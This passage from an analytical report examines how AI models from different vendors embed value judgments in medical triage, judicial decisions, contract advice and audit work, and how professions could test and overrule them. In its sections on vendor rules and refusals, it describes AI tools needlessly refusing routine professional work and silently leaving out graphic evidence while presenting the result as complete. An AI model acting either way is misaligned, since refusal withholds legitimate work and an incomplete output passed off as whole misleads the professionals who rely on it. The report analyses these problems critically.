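OpenEvidence was more cautious about emergencies. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it the same 960 prompts, and it recommended too little urgency in only 12.5% of its answers about clear emergencies. The two products were almost equally cautious about minor complaints, with OpenEvidence recommending more care than necessary in 68.0% of its answers and ChatGPT Health in 64.8%. OpenEvidence also declined to name a level of urgency in 65 cases, all of which were less urgent and had no test results.

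The products can therefore give opposite advice about the same patient. A man with a severe asthma attack might read in ChatGPT Health that he can wait until tomorrow, while a doctor who entered his symptoms into OpenEvidence might read that he should go to hospital now. It is less certain that the vendors' priorities explain this difference. If OpenEvidence had a lower threshold for recommending every kind of care, it should have recommended too much care for minor complaints more often than ChatGPT Health, but the difference was small. OpenEvidence may be more cautious only near the line between urgent and emergency care, or it may be better at recognising these two conditions.

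Some of ChatGPT Health's behaviour doesn't look like a priority anyone chose deliberately. A 27-year-old man reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 answers when he described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the prompt added normal laboratory results, even though those results didn't make him any safer.

The test's format, which required one of four letters and allowed no follow-up questions, also influenced the answers. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original emergency cases to six other models. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and 50% of answers when they could respond freely. All of the free answers that were rated too low told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the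 scale counted as less than an emergency. The effect was reversed in a separate asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words. Two Claude models were right in either format.

In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes another response to the study, which reports that the model asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases once it was allowed to. The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often real patients get dangerous advice. The comparison with OpenEvidence is somewhat more reliable because both products were given the same prompts, but a rigid format may have hurt one more than the other.

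OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not "intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people will still use it to decide whether they need a doctor. The disclaimer may matter in court, but users can't learn from it when the product will advise them to see one.

General chatbots also differ in how often they underrate serious cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of answers to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Users can't rely on a model's stated confidence to spot these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 answers that underrated a psychiatric emergency, and the chatbots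 rated their confidence as high in all 23.

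## Refusals and contested judgments in legal and accounting work

Lawyers and accountants also make value judgments, though these look less dramatic than choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one. A lawyer has to judge whether a court will bend a rule for a sympathetic client, and an auditor how much doubt about a company's survival justifies a public warning. A vendor's model may lean one way on such questions, as models did in the medical tests, or it may decline to help.

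### A model in the judge's seat

Two experiments have compared models with federal judges who decided the same invented or adapted cases. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which should have made no legal difference, and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character, but the judges responded more to his character.

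In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. The same had been true of law students.

The two researchers then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They told it to consider sympathy and asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited. The model still dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant. The failed prediction matters most to practising lawyers, who usually want to know what a court will do. A tool that dismisses such facts could advise a sympathetic client to give up a case she had a fair chance of winning.

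The second experiment began with *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. Some had to apply a rule that selects the law of the place of the accident, while others had to apply a standard that selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions, and no effect of sympathy.

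Posner and Saran later gave this case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, some judges made plain factual or legal mistakes.

Guessing between two states would give a score of about 50%, but the judges may have had a reason for their choices. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 working paper reports that many of them awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. A judge who always chose the law without a cap would be right only when that law applied, or about half the time. The score of 52% could therefore partly reflect a shared view that injured people deserve full compensation. Lutzi's *Law Matters—Less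 Than We Thought* (2023), which includes the researchers' own summary, also mentions some bias towards plaintiffs.

### Whether judges should always follow the rule

Posner calls the models formalists because they apply the legal rules and disregard everything else. Legal realists, the rival school, observe that judges also respond to fairness and circumstances, and many people think judges should. A score for "legally correct" answers counts every decision based on them as an error. Posner and Saran acknowledge this limitation, since a judge applying an open-ended standard may just be using the discretion it allows.

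They defend the judges' departures from the rules. Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, quotes their remark that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because people can set a rule aside when it would lead to a bad outcome. They also argue that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so anyone who rates it above the judges must also rate students above the judges. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because students may be worse than judges at most of the job and still be better at ignoring whether they like the defendant.

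Consistency also protects people whom judges dislike. If a judge gives a sympathetic defendant a better outcome than the law provides, an unsympathetic one with the same legal case does worse by comparison. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber makes a broader argument from predictability. He imagines a new country where a state-run model called Judge.AI decides every case. Citizens can describe a planned action to it, and its answer binds the court if they go ahead. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a law as ordinary readers would understand them, must welcome this system because people could know what the law requires before they act.

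His argument assumes that Judge.AI is neutral and never changes its answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested models of the GPT-4o generation on 500 hard questions from real cases. The models sometimes named different winners when asked the same question again, even with randomness set as low as possible. GPT-5's perfect score suggests that newer models are steadier when the law is clear, but it is weak evidence about close cases. A vendor's model can also change with any update, whereas Kieffaber's citizens could rely on the answer they received.

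Posner suggests that the models' formalism comes from their training on judicial opinions, which give the official legal reasons for a decision and leave out much of what influenced the judge. If so, nobody needs to have chosen it, and models from different vendors could share it because they learned from the same opinions. Posner told his audience that in a close case he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

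### Asking a model what a word means

Some judges have begun to consult models about language. In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a contractor whose insurance covered "landscaping" had installed an in-ground trampoline, and someone was hurt on it. As Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* explains, the federal appeals court ruled against him because his insurance application included a statement that he did not build recreational equipment. The case did not turn on the meaning of "landscaping", but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately about how he had tried to determine that meaning.

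Dictionaries had not helped Newsom, so he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer was that it means altering the visible features of a piece of land for "aesthetic or practical purposes". Newsom proposed that judges consider models as one tool alongside dictionaries, because the models are trained on an enormous range of everyday writing. He recommended that judges publish their questions and the answers, and he also pointed out weaknesses. Corbo recounts that ChatGPT's definition of "toboggan" included only the sled, although in some regions the word means a hat.

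In a second case, the court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked several models what that phrase ordinarily means. According to The Decoder, their definitions required direct contact or a device, in agreement with the dictionaries. He has since told a Harvard Law School audience that judges should not ask ChatGPT to answer the very question a case presents.

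Some evidence supports his proposal. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, cite two research teams whose results from language models matched a survey of 2,800 English speakers fairly well. The survey asked which objects count as a "vehicle", a question from a classic puzzle about a sign that bans vehicles from a park.

Other tests were less favourable. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and worded each question in nine ways. A model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. The test was severe, since some wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too, and most of the models were small. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same verdict under at least eight wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes.

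With the plainest wording, GPT-4's answers predicted the majority view of ordinary people in 83% of disputes, after the researchers adjusted its scale to fit the human data. Always answering "covered" would have matched that view in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracked and damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's answer strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people favoured paying it.

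Newer commercial models have the same problem. Carissa Chen sent more than 800,000 queries to 16 of them, according to Harvard Law School. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one praising the colour red, could change whether a model called a tomato a vegetable. A lawyer could therefore reword a question until the model gave the answer her client needed. Chen does think the models can help find easy cases. If many of them agree however the question is worded, the word's meaning may be clear.

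The deeper objection is that some words have no single ordinary meaning, and a better model would not answer it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for a model's tendency to pick one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones. "Landscaping" might cover only work that improves how a garden looks, or any reshaping of the ground. A judge who picks one reading has to give reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal. A model's answer looks like a fact about English, so the choice behind it is easy to miss.

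Pruss and Allen add that deciding what a law covers always involves a judgment about what it should cover. A survey of ordinary people, or a model that perfectly reproduced its results, would not give a judge the democratic authority to make that judgment.

AI grading can drop a defensible reading of the rules, as a small study of exam marking shows. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules did not cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models matched or came close to the majority's. Anyone who chose a grading model for its agreement with the examiners would also lose the minority's reading.

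If more judges followed Newsom, a vendor's default could gain legal force without first becoming customary practice. A lawyer who expected the court to ask ChatGPT what a clause meant would have good reason to ask it first and draft the clause to suit the answer.

### Advice on breaking a contract

Vendors' models differ in how they lean on legal questions. Suppose a supplier has promised machine parts to one customer when another offers $5,000 more for them. Breaking the promise would cost the first customer $2,000, which the supplier would have to pay in damages. The supplier would gain $3,000 and the first customer would be no worse off. Some scholars see nothing wrong with such a breach, because they view a contract as an option to perform or pay damages. Others see a contract as a promise that people should keep even when breaking it is profitable.

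In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) tested whether five models would recommend breaching a contract. GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. All the models had correctly worked out when breach would be profitable, so errors in arithmetic do not explain the gap. Rizner, who works for a legal software company, concludes that a firm choosing a model is also choosing a philosophy of contract.

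Telling a model to act as the client's attorney had no consistent effect. It raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of recommending breach by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 and left GPT-5's at 100%. A clause fixing the damages in advance raised the models' rate of recommending breach by an average of 8.9 points. People react to such clauses in the same way.

As with the medical dilemmas, models on the market differ in what they recommend, but a firm that uses only one may see only one side of the question. A lawyer whose tool always recommends breach will still know that her client could honor the contract, but she may be slower to ask whether the client would want to, or how a reputation for breaking contracts would harm the client.

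### Accounting judgments the standards leave open

Accounting had a default of this kind long before AI. An error in a company's accounts is material if it could change the decisions of someone relying on them. Many accountants start from a rule of thumb that errors below 5% of profit are probably immaterial, although the accounting standards contain no such threshold. In 1999, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission warned companies and auditors not to rely on the percentage alone. For a company with $10 million in profit, the 5% threshold would be $500,000, but an error of $300,000 can still be material if, for example, it hides that the company missed the profit target for its managers' bonuses.

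An AI tool that proposed 5% would repeat a custom that a regulator has already criticised. If it proposed a different figure, such as 4% or 7%, it could spread a number that no one has examined to every firm that uses it.

Judging whether a company will survive is harder. US accounting rules require managers to assess whether the company will probably be unable to pay its debts as they fall due in the year after it issues its accounts. If so, they must consider whether their plans remove the doubt. A plan counts only if the company will probably carry it out and it will probably work. The auditor then reaches her own conclusion and adds a warning to her report if substantial doubt remains.

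Suppose a furniture maker has $2 million in cash and loses $150,000 a month. It must repay a bank loan of $1.5 million in nine months, when it will have only $650,000 left:

2,000,000 − 9 × 150,000 = 650,000

A company's managers plan to renew its loan. The bank has renewed it twice before but has not promised to do so again. One auditor may think the past renewals make another probable, while a second may give them little weight because the bank is free to refuse and the company's finances have got worse. The rules do not settle the disagreement, because they define "probable" as likely to happen and give no percentage.

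A premature warning can cause the failure it predicts, because lenders and suppliers who read it may pull out. Without a warning, people may keep lending to a company that cannot repay them. The formula for sending a patient to hospital also applies here, with M now meaning how many times worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. An auditor who thought a missed failure four times as bad would warn once the chance of failure passed 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. The word "probable" implies a much higher threshold. If it means 70%, then M is about 0.43, and under the rules a false alarm counts as more than twice as bad as a missed failure. The standard setters have therefore already made part of the value judgment. A model that learned to be cautious with the general public might warn too early by their standard.

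A permissive model that routinely accepted unsigned loan renewals could instead lead auditors to see them as sufficient, and an expert witness could later say so in good faith. An audit firm could check which way its own tool leans by repeatedly giving it the furniture maker's figures and changing only the strength of the bank's commitment.

### What vendors' rules say

Vendors also decide which professional tasks their models will do at all, partly through published behaviour rules and partly through usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model.

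The usage policies give licensed professionals considerable latitude. OpenAI's October 2025 policies bar customers from offering tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic requires companies whose consumer products give legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review the output. A lawyer who uses a model to prepare her own advice can satisfy both policies because she is the professional. The policies therefore leave her responsible for checking the work, as her profession's conduct rules already do.

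AI vendors' rules for model behaviour rely increasingly on the model's judgment. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. The company also removed much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 treats needless refusals and excessive warnings as real drawbacks. Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should be open about doing so and not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best work.

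Broad values should produce fewer absurd refusals than a list of banned topics, but their effects are harder to predict, as with the "most significant relationship" standard that the judges had to apply. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe research in which several models applied principles from Anthropic's constitution to the same situations. When the models had to decide what would benefit humanity, they disagreed in 85% of the situations. Benefit to humanity is a vaguer standard than most rules a lawyer will encounter, but the result suggests that two vendors could publish the same principle and still refuse different tasks.

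### Refusals and silent omissions

A professional can respond to a refusal only if she notices it. Suppose a public defender represents a man accused of a stabbing. She uploads the witness statements to an AI tool and asks for a timeline that points out any contradictions. The tool might refuse because the statements describe serious violence. This would frustrate her, since violent evidence is a normal part of her work, but she would know she had to use another tool or build the timeline herself.

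The tool might instead produce a timeline that leaves out the most graphic passages. Those passages could include the only mention that the attacker was left-handed, and her client is right-handed. The timeline would look complete, so she would find the gap only by rereading the statements, which is the work she was trying to avoid.

The same distinction applies in the other professions. When OpenEvidence declined to name a level of urgency in some triage tests, a doctor would have seen that she had no answer. But an auditor who asked for a draft note on the furniture maker's loan might receive a well-written paragraph that omits the bank's right to refuse renewal.

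Omissions are also more likely than refusals to become custom. Professionals complain about refusals, and vendors have a reason to fix them if they lose customers. If most drafting tools leave out the same unusual defence or disclosure, users have nothing to complain about, and younger practitioners may never learn that it belongs there, even if no vendor intended this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that training rewards a single confident answer, which makes a model less likely to mention the alternatives. They suggest that products show several readings side by side or let users ask for the alternatives.

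### Versions for verified professionals

Vendors can avoid many needless refusals by checking who the user is. A question about a lethal dose that would look alarming from an anonymous member of the public is routine from a hospital pharmacist. OpenEvidence built its product for clinicians, and OpenAI has released a version of ChatGPT for them. Law firms can buy tools such as Harvey that are designed to handle evidence of crimes, abuse and fraud. These products considerably reduce the risk that a vendor's rules for the general public will restrict professional work.

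Specialised AI tools help only the professionals who use them. Accountants in the tax research survey used public models far more often than AI made for tax work. A solo criminal lawyer with a general subscription may get the same refusals as the public even though a large firm does not.

A professional version of a model may differ in the advice it gives as well as in the tasks it refuses. In Rizner and Krzus's experiment, telling models to act as an attorney made one much more likely to recommend breach and another much less likely, although the facts and the law stayed the same. A firm that moves from the public version of a model to the lawyers' version should therefore compare the advice the two versions give as well as the tasks they accept.

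## Whether professions can inspect and overrule vendors

A law firm can check its vendor's choices by comparing two versions of a model. A profession could do such checks once for all its members. It would have to see how the tool behaves, understand the results and have some way to make the vendor respond. Accounting has the most experience of this, because small audit firms have bought manuals and checklists from publishers for decades.

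### How accountants reviewed vendors' manuals

The AICPA's peer review manual already had standards for reviewing quality control materials (AICPA 1993). An accounting firm examined and rated a publisher's materials, and an AICPA committee decided whether to accept the firm's report. According to AuditFile's *Peer Review and QCM*, a set of Wiley's audit materials received a "pass" in May 2018, and the committee accepted the result three days later.

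The AICPA had no authority over publishers, but it could give them a commercial reason to take part by making unreviewed products more expensive to use. Thomson Reuters' *Peer Review Reports in PPC* explains why the company paid for reviews of PPC, its line of audit manuals. If a manual had no review, or a rating below "pass", each customer's own peer reviewer had to run extra tests on the firm's methods, and the customer paid for them. Customers of a rival with a passing review avoided that expense.

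In May 2022 the AICPA dropped these reviews. A vendor now publishes a description of its materials and may hire an accounting firm to examine both. The AICPA's *Exposure Draft, Criteria for Quality Control Materials (QCM) Content* (2022) presents the examination as optional. Peer reviewers must still ask about parts of a firm's quality system that come from outside, and the AICPA's current standards (2026) give purchased materials as an example. It is less clear whether using a vendor that skips the examination still costs a firm more.

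A firm can also evaluate the materials itself. AuditFile quotes the AICPA's advice to compare the materials with the professional standards, compare the standards with the materials, and then apply the materials to an imagined client. The second comparison can reveal requirements that the vendor left out. But many small firms buy a manual because they lack time for this kind of work.

The criteria for the optional examination fit AI defaults surprisingly well. Thomson Reuters' *Independent Accountant's Report*, from April 2024, shows how an examiner applied them to one PPC guide. Under the criteria, the materials must:

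- agree with the standards they reproduce, and not omit relevant requirements
- identify the assumptions and judgments that went into them
- mark any content that rests on common practice, or on the vendor's own opinion, and not on a standard.

An audit program that proposed checking 25 invoices would therefore have to identify that number as the publisher's judgment. AuditFile labels every step of its 2027 program as a requirement, explanatory material from the standards, its own guidance or accepted practice. That program has yet to be examined. If an AI tool's output carried such labels, an expert witness would be less likely to mistake a number set by the vendor for one set by the profession.

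However, labels would not make the number a good one. The criteria are used to check materials against written standards, so where a standard leaves a choice open, any default consistent with it can pass. The older reviews also did not stop auditors from completing standard programs without tailoring them to the client.

### What firms must do about outside providers

Since 15 December 2025, audit firms have had to comply with the quality management standard SQMS No. 1. They have until 15 December 2026 to complete the first yearly evaluation of their quality systems (AICPA, *Quality Management*, 2026). A firm that uses a vendor's software remains responsible for its quality system. It must consider how the product could harm the quality of its audits and aim to use only products that are appropriate for the work.

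According to the standard's explanatory material, a firm judging a product may consider how often the vendor updates it, what limits apply to its use and what outside examiners have found. The firm may also prohibit an application, or a single feature, until it has established that it works properly. An audit firm could therefore let staff use an AI tool to summarise contracts but not to propose sample sizes.

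The firm has these options, but the standard gives it no right to inspect the vendor's model. The firm can refuse a product, though a five-person practice that finds a questionable default has little chance of persuading a large vendor to change it.

### The British regulator's work on AI in audit

In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published its first guidance on AI in audit, together with a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools.

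The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that all six firms tested tools before releasing them widely, although some had not written down their policies. Only two recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions in the approval documents, while others covered these in training and guidance. When the firms bought from outside vendors, they all considered the vendor's controls, data security and confidentiality. These checks help protect clients' information, but they would not reveal whether a tool accepts unsigned loan renewals too readily.

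None of the firms formally measured whether the tools improved audits. In Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025), KPMG's UK head of audit quality calls AI's effect on quality "a subjective matter" and says the firm monitors how widely its staff adopt each tool. Adoption figures don't show whether an auditor agreed with a tool's default or never considered it.

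The FRC followed this in March 2026 with guidance on generative AI and on agents, systems that carry out several steps towards a goal. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC calls it the first of its kind from any audit regulator. In the guidance itself, *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), the FRC accepts that firms usually cannot obtain a language model's training data and may not be able to examine the internal logic of bought components, so it puts more weight on testing the tool's output. Those tests should include ordinary cases, unusual ones, a varied mixture, and cases that probe known weaknesses such as overconfidence.

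One of its worked examples shows how an audit firm can replace a vendor's default with its own. The hypothetical firm builds a tool that summarises a client's board minutes. Its technical team writes the instructions in advance, including one to keep any matter whose relevance is uncertain. That instruction reflects a value judgment, because it accepts a longer summary to reduce the risk of missing something. The firm makes this judgment deliberately, for all its teams, and tests the results.

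The guidance also suggests that a second model can review the first one's work, because different models may have different biases. Firms have reason to be cautious about this, because models can share errors. In Kohli's experiment, nine models were worth only about two independent votes.

Smaller firms will find the guidance harder to use. The FRC wrote it for central technical teams, which smaller firms may not have, and noted in its 2025 review that firms other than the largest are more likely to buy tools from vendors. *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, recommends starting with the worked examples because the document takes time to digest.

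### Testing a model that keeps changing

The PPC examination covered a single edition, which Thomson Reuters completed in October 2023 and left unchanged. The examiner reported about six months later, and customers could rely on the opinion because they were using the same text the examiner had reviewed. Customers have no such assurance with a model that the vendor can update at any time. In Chandak and colleagues' medical dilemmas, a newer OpenAI model differed from its predecessor in six of 50 cases.

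The FRC's guidance advises firms to monitor changes to a tool's components and to control whether and how those changes reach their auditors. A firm may choose to approve a tool again after an update that materially alters its performance. But the firm can only find out whether performance has changed by testing the tool, and it may not know about an update if the vendor runs the model on its own servers.

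A firm could keep a fixed set of test cases and run them again after every update. If an update changes the answer in a share p of all cases, the chance that n randomly chosen test cases reveal at least one change is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an update affected 12% of cases, as in the medical dilemmas, the firm would have about a 92% chance of detecting the change by testing 20 cases. If the update affected only 1% of cases, that chance would fall to 18%, and the firm would need to test about 300 cases for a 95% chance. The calculation assumes that the model answers consistently between updates. If it doesn't, the firm has to run each case several times to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

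The cases must also include questions with more than one acceptable answer. A test of only clear errors would not detect that a tool had moved from 25 invoices to 20. Few small firms could build and maintain such a test, but a professional body could run one and publish the results for every version.

### How doctors removed race from two routine tests

Medicine has already overruled choices that were built into its software. One was the adjustment for Black patients in the kidney-function formula. The 2009 version multiplied their results by 1.159, which made their kidneys appear healthier. In the United States, patients can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A patient whose unadjusted result was 18 therefore missed the threshold if she was Black:

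18 × 1.159 = 20.9

Some hospitals dropped the race adjustment on their own, starting with Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston in 2017. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a national task force in 2020, and it recommended the race-free formula in September 2021.

Laboratories then had to reprogram their systems. Some large ones did so within about six months, while others took longer. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for allocating organs, had more power than the two societies because transplant hospitals must follow its policies. It banned race-based estimates from July 2022, ten months after the task force reported. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to identify Black patients who had lost waiting time because of the old formula and apply to have it restored. By spring 2024, more than 14,000 patients had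 received credit for lost time.

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and its software compares the result with what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would achieve. The software often also asked for the patient's race and, in older versions, lowered the expected value for Black patients by 10% to 15%. A man who blows out 3.2 litres when the expected value is 4.0 reaches 80% of it, which may prompt further tests. If the software lowers the expected value by 15%, to 3.4 litres, he reaches 94% and looks healthy.

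In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of reference values for everyone in lung function tests. Researchers had published suitable equations only months earlier. Clinics then depended on equipment makers to add the equations to their software, and no body comparable to the transplant network could set a single date for the switch, so the change spread gradually.

Removing the adjustment also required value judgments. *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) estimated that race-neutral values could raise yearly disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and lower those to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. More Black patients would also appear to have damaged lungs, which could get them earlier treatment but might exclude some from physically demanding jobs. The thoracic society could weigh these effects in public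 because the old equations were published and anyone could recalculate a patient's result. If a language model puts chemotherapy before comfort care, there is no single number that critics can find and remove.

### Labelling a model's values

Doctors could partly make up for this by observing what a model recommends across many cases. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system, a label called Values In the Model that would accompany a clinical tool and describe how it handles conflicts between values.

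One example is a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system that a hospital has configured to earn fees might recommend a scan to rule out rare but serious conditions. An insurer's system might recommend waiting and physical therapy. Both recommendations are defensible, so the man's doctor could not detect the financial motive from either one alone.

Researchers would produce the label by building a large library of cases and asking doctors, patients, insurers, ethicists and others how they would resolve them. They would then give the same cases to the tool. The label might show that the tool's answers usually match those of most insurers and differ from those of most patients, or that it tends to recommend aggressive treatment. Developers would add to the label anything they had deliberately built in, such as an instruction to save money.

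Labels on AI tools would reveal hidden leanings without requiring everyone to agree on the right answer. In one case, a young woman in hospital with anorexia refuses to eat. When clinicians were asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. A hospital could learn from the label which of these its tool favours, and might then decide that staff should discuss such cases before they consult the tool.

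The obstacles are mostly practical. The recoding in Chandak and colleagues' study showed that a value profile depends a good deal on how physicians code the cases. A label that reports a tool's choices in particular kinds of case would probably be more reliable than one that gives "autonomy" a percentage. The label would also need a version number and an expiry date. Goldberg and colleagues add that the library would regularly need new cases, because vendors may train later models on the existing ones. They also propose logging what tools recommend in practice, since a tool might behave differently with real patients.

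### The federal disclosure rule

US regulators have been moving away from mandatory labels. Healthcare Dive reports that a 2023 rule, which took effect at the start of 2025, introduced "model cards" for decision-support tools. The rule covered predictive tools in certified health record software, such as sepsis alerts, and required vendors to tell users 31 things about each tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for it, which patients it was for, what data it learned from, how well it performed and its known risks.

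These facts would help a hospital compare two sepsis alerts. The item on funding would also help with alerts like Practice Fusion's pain alert. But the list had no item for how a tool chooses between defensible options, so it would not have revealed a preference for scanning at six months. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applied to tools that came as part of certified software. An app that doctors downloaded themselves was not covered.

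In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) proposed removing the model card requirement and many others because it considered them unnecessary, duplicative or too burdensome. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule of 26 October 2026 as much narrower. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, whereas the final rule removes 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The final rule still removes the model card requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

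ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the main effective date at 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, and delays a few provisions until 1 January 2027. When hospitals negotiate a contract, they can still ask for the information that the old rule gave to large hospital groups and rural clinics alike. A large group may get it, but a rural clinic has much less bargaining power.

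### Who tests legal AI tools

Legal regulators have checked some AI services, mainly ones that serve the public directly. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. Before authorising the firm, the regulator looked at how it would check its output, protect confidential information and avoid invented sources. The system may not propose case law, and named solicitors remain accountable for its work. Utah's Supreme Court has also licensed and monitored new kinds of legal service since 2020.

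These regulators were deciding whether a business could serve clients, not testing the research and drafting tools that ordinary lawyers buy. It is not clear that any bar association or court systematically tests those tools. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 leaves it to each lawyer to understand the tool she uses and decide how much to check.

University researchers have tested some vendors' products, but they depend on the vendors' cooperation. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found that each gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The products have changed a lot since then. The team could not at first get access to Thomson Reuters' main AI research tool, which the company provided after the researchers had published results for another of its products.

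If no professional body tests these tools, each firm has to test them itself or trust the vendor. A large firm can have several lawyers run the same assignment through competing products, but a solo practitioner probably can't.

Courts are unlikely to detect one-sided defaults in vendors' products. If a drafting tool puts the same landlord-friendly clause into thousands of leases, each tenant's lawyer sees one lease, and no judge sees the pattern. A bar association could find it by giving several products the same instructions, first for a landlord and then for a tenant, and measuring how far each draft departs from a balanced lease. It could then publish the results.

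### What each profession has and lacks

The kidney formula changed because doctors could read it, specialists knew how to test a replacement, and the transplant network could require hospitals to use the new one. The laboratories that ran the calculation also had little financial interest in keeping race in the formula. The professions are in a much weaker position to change language models.

| Need | Accounting | Medicine | Law |
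|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Some vendors let examiners check their manuals, but firms rarely see how a model works | Federal disclosure for some record software is ending | Testers depend on subscriptions and vendors' consent |
| Expertise | Strong in the largest firms | Strong in specialty societies and teaching hospitals | Found mostly in universities and large firms |
| Power to require changes | Standards and peer review bind firms, not vendors | Guidelines influence doctors, and a few bodies can bind hospitals | Courts and bars can discipline lawyers, not vendors |
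| Independence from vendors | The AICPA helps to develop audit software | Journals and societies license content to vendors | The main legal publishers also sell AI tools |

Accounting has the best means of influencing vendors, though they are indirect. If the AICPA again made peer review more expensive for firms with unexamined tools, and extended this to AI products, vendors would have a reason to submit each major version for testing. Medicine has more researchers who already know how to test models, but no comparable way to make users pay more for an untested one. Law is weaker in both respects, although a court could require lawyers who use AI for filings to choose tools that have passed a published test.

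Tests controlled by a professional body could favour established vendors, which can afford repeated examinations, and so push more of the profession towards the same few products. The AICPA would also have a conflict of interest. Its technology subsidiary, CPA.com, has developed audit software with the vendor Caseware, so the AICPA would be setting tests for Caseware's competitors.

### Content deals between professions and vendors

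Medical journals and societies have a more direct connection with vendors because they supply some of the content that vendors' tools use to answer questions. OpenEvidence, for example, has licensing agreements that give it material its competitors may lack.

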